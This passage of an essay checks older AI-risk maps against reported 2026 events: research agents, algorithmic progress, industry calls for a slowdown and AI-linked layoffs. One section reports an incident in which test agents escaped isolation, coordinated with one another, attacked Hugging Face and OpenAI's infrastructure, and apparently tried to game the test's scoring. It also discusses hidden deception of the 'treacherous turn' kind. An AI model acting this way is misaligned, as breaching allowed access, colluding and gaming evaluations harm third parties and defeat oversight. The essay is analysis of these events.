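| MTAIR | AI systems form a coalition | Supports unplanned cooperation, not a takeover |
| Pause model | Alarm leads to restraint | Supports brief restraint; lasting restraint is open |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces workers | Small effect on total employment so far |

### One agent or many?

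In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, "Agentive AGI?" asks whether the first AGI will be best modelled as a "unitary, unbounded, goal-directed agent". These are three separate properties, and AI systems in 2026 did not have all three.

AI agents now plan and carry out research tasks that would take a person hours, so they are goal-directed in the ordinary sense. But they are not unitary. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The agents' goals are also usually bounded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes people setting the research priorities. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that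 agents completed successfully.

The question in the neighbouring box, "Incentive for agentive AGI?", has a clearer answer. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. Use on that scale is good evidence that agents offer an advantage, although a company that sells them has extra reasons to use them. The same evidence supports Carlsmith's second proposition.

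Under "Modularity over integration?", Cottier and Shah thought that separate AI systems would benefit from specialising but have difficulty delegating work and sharing information, compared with one integrated system. OpenAI's researchers use a modular team of integrated agents, in which a person or an agent starts several more agents, each built on a general-purpose model. The 2019 diagram has no box for this arrangement, although MTAIR's definition of HLMI allows for it.

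The record does not show which design is better, because spending on agents rose along with the size of the teams. But it does count against Drexler's forecast of specialised services. One question in the 2019 diagram is whether AI systems would continue to lack broad capabilities. They have since gained them, and the same systems now write code, answer scientific questions and monitor experiments.

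### Does machine learning scale?

The box "ML scales to AGI?" is about whether the machine learning methods of 2019 could reach human-level general intelligence without fundamental changes. Cottier and Shah listed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, among the assumptions behind those methods.

Much of the progress since then has come from the same approach. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with more reinforcement learning and the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute a growing share of the gains to methods that developers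 apply after a model's initial training, though larger training runs still help.

This favours a yes, but someone could argue that reasoning models were a fundamental change. Cottier and Shah anticipated that dispute and suggested that it mattered more whether safety research on current systems would apply to later, more dangerous ones. The record on that point is encouraging for people who chose to work on machine learning, since today's most capable systems descend from the ones they studied.

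### The AI that does AI research

The research agents at OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest thing so far to the seed AI in Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH, and they were developed from general-purpose language models. ASI-PATH has no box for that route. Its branch for human-level general AI has only two entries: networks of AIs, such as an internet that one day "wakes up", and a catch-all called "other AGI". The route through language models fits only under the catch-all.

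Whole brain emulation, by contrast, has its own branch with three steps, but none of these research agents came from emulation. This doesn't contradict the tree, which needs only one of its routes to succeed. It shows that the amount of detail in a branch is a poor guide to how likely the branch is.

Current events look most similar to the route in which a specialist AI is best at coding and AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI.

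The description fits only partly, because these agents are broad systems and perform unevenly even within AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they also failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Completing tasks also does not necessarily speed up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research its Claude models lead, meaning they do most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has looked for the effect on the pace of progress in two reports. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one company, and *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which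 people used one of two Claude models to make a training program run faster.

| Measurement | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October | Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate |
| Anthropic: research led by Claude | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Depends partly on ratings by Claude |
| METR: Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks | 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | No control group |
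| METR: human time needed with a newer model | 4.4 hours to match what people achieved in eight hours with an older one | A pilot with a single task |

METR judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot properly check this judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

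Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical of the company data. Naam compares two estimates of how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives almost 27 hours for the best models in September 2026, but Naam's ratios imply only about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The high threshold explains part of the gap. If a quarter of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible as written, no agent can reach 80% at any length, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as forecasts of what agents can do at work.

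Reliability matters more when people aren't involved. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a researcher who can quickly check its work and have it try again. An AI that improves itself without help must complete long sequences of steps. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time and cannot detect its errors, it will complete ten steps only 11% of the time. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early results from a test of innovation.

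The 2019 diagram describes the present situation better than ASI-PATH does. Its box "Recursive self improvement?" distinguishes a single AI that improves itself from automation spread across the whole research process, and events so far resemble the second. OpenAI's staff sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. ASI-PATH has only one event here, the creation of a seed AI, so it cannot show people and AI sharing the work or how their shares change.

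The speed-up is also limited when people still do part of the work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. If a project takes ten days and agents do eight days of that work ten times faster, the project still takes 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. Whether AI research speeds up dramatically therefore depends heavily on the last tasks left to people, and the evidence so far doesn't settle whether it will.

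### Hardware and algorithms

MTAIR treats hardware and AI progress as separate inputs. This separation has held up well, since judging progress only by the size of training runs would have underestimated it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high.

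Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) quotes an older estimate of three and gives a range of 16 to 60 for recent models. The differences quickly become enormous:

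| Estimate | Reduction in compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate, data from 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 9 times |
| Epoch AI | 6 times | 36 times |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | 256 times |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | 3,600 times |

These figures measure different things. The older estimate covers only initial training. MIRI looks at the cheapest model to reach a given level, which may be a later developer's improvement on others' work. Epoch AI's figure is probably more relevant to when HLMI first arrives. MIRI's is more relevant to another question in MTAIR, whether many projects will have comparable HLMI, because it suggests that followers can catch up cheaply.

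The two inputs also affect each other, and this feedback is one of MTAIR's acknowledged omissions. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out new algorithms. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as people used agents more. But the company also had much more compute than in 2025, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from agents.

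### When AI systems cooperated without permission

In MTAIR, one route to a decisive strategic advantage begins when several HLMI systems form a coalition. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

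This is strong evidence that AI systems can cooperate on a harmful project that nobody assigned to them. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because the agents were not HLMI, gained nothing close to a decisive advantage, and pursued a narrow goal, a test score. They all came from one developer, whereas MTAIR's coalition route also covers cooperation between the AI systems of rival companies, which might be harder.

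The incident also bears on the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. People discovered the misbehaviour long before the agents could have taken over, as Goertzel's "sordid stumble" would predict. However, the public record can contain only deceptions that people have noticed, so it would not include an AI that was waiting for a better opportunity, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn". One discovered attack is therefore evidence that some AI systems give themselves away, but not that all of them will.

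In ASI-PATH, the box for escaping containment concerns an AI that is already superintelligent, so the map has no box for agents like these, which got out of a test while people could still stop them. MTAIR has no box for regaining control. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which it ran training environments, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. A map without a box for recovery can represent this episode only as harmless or as a step towards permanent loss of control, and it was neither.

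### From alarm to restraint

In the AI Safety Camp team's pause model, public alarm slows AI development through regulation. In response to the July incidents, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, without waiting for a law. The model's main loops do not include this path from accident to company policy.

The restraint also shifted work to other models, which a single minus sign doesn't show. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% during the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that fall. A rule that covers one dangerous model may therefore move research elsewhere while barely reducing the total. Moving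 work to weaker models may still be safer, but the pause model would need another arrow to show the shift.

Alarm has also led to calls for wider limits. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not support a general pause, but in November he proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Under his proposal, developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

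David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to protect established companies. In the pause model, resistance comes from industry lobbying. In this case, some industry leaders asked for rules and a political adviser objected, so the model is wrong about which side at least some of the actors take. It is not yet clear whether the demands will become binding limits.

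Meanwhile, companies have continued to develop AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This fits both Tan's argument that fear alone does not slow developers and Sacks's suspicion that established companies want rules for their own benefit, so the speed of development alone can't show which is right.

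If governments and companies agreed on a limit, they would need a way to measure it. Pachocki suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan points out that later reinforcement learning does not affect this measure. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning, which is associated with the acceleration since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

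### From AI to lost jobs

The loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe begins when AI replaces people at work. In November 2026, US unemployment was 4.0%, though hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This effect is real but far too small to show that the economy is becoming less dependent on people.

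The layoff count leaves out jobs that companies never filled, and it may include cuts they would have made anyway but blamed on AI. Building data centres also adds jobs, an effect for which the disempowerment loop has no arrow. Goldman estimated that construction work connected to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its usual trend, though these jobs could disappear when the building boom ends.

The change is larger inside AI companies. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. One team that used to help researchers with technical problems had stopped holding office hours because fewer people came. The Rundown AI reported a survey that asked 101 people about a hypothetical trade, in which they would lose part of their team but could use the most advanced agents for three months. The median answer was to give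 up 40% of the team.

The next part of the loop requires researchers to lose influence, and none of this shows that they have. People at OpenAI still decide which ideas to pursue and whether to release a model. In August, high-level planning was a very small share of what the agents wrote. If that share rose and people began approving the plans without understanding them, that would be better evidence for gradual disempowerment than more layoffs.
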